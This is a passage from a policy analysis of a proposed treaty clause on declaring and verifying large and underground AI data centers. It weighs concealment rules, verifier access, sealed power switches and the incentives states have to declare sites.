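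5. **Continuing access.** Verifiers may monitor the site continuously and enter any part of it within 24 hours. If they lose access for any reason, the party shall keep the chips switched off, and the site shall count as "unverified".
6. **Buried sites.** The party shall let verifiers survey every tunnel and meter every power line and cooling outlet. It shall place the main power switch outside the rock, where verifiers can seal it in the "off" position.
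7. **Concealment.** A party conceals a site if it fails to declare it on time, gives a false or incomplete location or design, or refuses for 30 days to give access that it could safely provide. Depth alone is not concealment.
8. **Protection.** No party shall attack a declared site while verifiers have the access described in paragraph 5.

The thresholds in paragraph 2 match the space and power that 10,000 H100s need. The clause covers only large sites and underground halls, so a state would still have to register smaller groups of chips under a rule like the draft treaty's.

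The clause would sort the five patterns as follows.

| Pattern | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Declared late | Concealment until the declaration, and more serious if chips have already arrived |
| Declared without location or access | Concealment once the deadline for the location has passed |
| Declared but used beyond its declaration | A breach of the limits on use, but not concealment of the site |
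| Dug but not yet equipped | Concealment if the hall exceeds the limits in paragraph 2 and the party has not declared it |
| Declared and then attacked | Unverified at first, and concealment only if the party refuses safe access for 30 days |

The reporting date is the clause's most obvious weakness. Photographs of a tunnel entrance don't show verifiers when a government made its decision, so the government can always claim that it decided later. At Fordow, the accounts of when work began differed by years. Paragraph 2 reduces the problem because it depends on the hall's size and power supply rather than the builder's intentions. But it would also apply to many metro stations and underground hydroelectric plants, and a government could avoid it by building several halls just below the limit.

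Paragraph 5 would cause arguments about safety. After an attack, the government would say the tunnels were dangerous, and the verifiers might disagree. Iran and the IAEA have had this dispute since 2025. An independent engineer could judge whether a roof was likely to fall, but nobody could promise the bombing had stopped. The rule that chips must stay off would limit the harm, as long as verifiers could watch the power supply from outside.

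The power switch in paragraph 6 is meant to replace some of the leverage that other states lose when they cannot bomb a site. It would give those states time but would not guarantee that the owner complies, because the owner could break the seal or bring in generators. However, breaking the seal would raise the alarm, and enough generators for a 100 MW site would be hard to hide.

No wording of the clause can help verifiers find a small data center that a government never declares. A state could comply fully at its large sites while running a few thousand undeclared chips in an office building. The clause would then only determine how to classify that building once someone had found it.

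Enforcement would still depend on politics. If a state expelled the verifiers and switched its chips back on, other states would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and force, and depth would make force less likely to work. Governments that expect to need force should therefore add a limit on hardening to the clause, though depth matters little to those that would never bomb a data center.

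### What a state gets for declaring

Declaring a data center also reveals its location to potential attackers. More generally, what a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the "transparency-security tradeoff." They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

The draft treaty makes this tradeoff especially hard for smaller countries. Every member would have to register the location of its chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. A Gulf state would therefore give two foreign powers the location of every large data center on its territory. The treaty also lets members attack a site if they have credible evidence of a violation. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States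 or China could probably block a finding against itself.

In return, the draft would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members and denial for sales to anyone else. Owners could also keep their declared chips and continue using them for permitted work. These terms offer a stronger incentive than Iran had to declare Fordow, since Iran did not depend on other countries for a steady supply of centrifuges. The incentive would be weakest for a state with a large stock of smuggled chips or its own chip industry, which China is building.

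A promise not to attack declared sites would also help. The agreement between India and Pakistan protects the nuclear facilities each country lists. But neither country inspects the other's sites under the agreement, so the lists can't rule out secret facilities. The United States and China could back such a promise with nuclear deterrence, as India and Pakistan do, but a smaller state would have to trust them to keep it.

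Paragraph 8 of the sample clause uses this bargain and adds inspection. A site would be protected only while verifiers had access, which would give the owner a reason to keep them there. The protection would have to end if verifiers found a serious violation, so owners would worry about false accusations. Negotiators could require verifiers to use the power switch first, and could allow an attack only if the owner overrode it.

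States could also delay handing over locations. A government could put each site's coordinates in a separate encrypted file and give the verifiers a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint would not reveal the location, but it would prevent the government from changing the file later. If verifiers suspected a building, the government would have to open the matching file. If it could not, the site was undeclared. Verifiers could also pick files at random and visit those sites, so each location would stay secret until its first inspection. Delaying disclosure would mean relaxing paragraph 3 of the clause and giving up continuous monitoring of a site until its file was opened, so it would suit small sites better than large ones.

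Secrecy protects small data centers better than large ones, as it does with enrichment plants. The owner of a small data center would therefore need a very reliable promise of safety before declaring it, although a rival might not bother to bomb it. Access to new chips would probably persuade more owners of small sites to declare them than a promise of safety from attack would.
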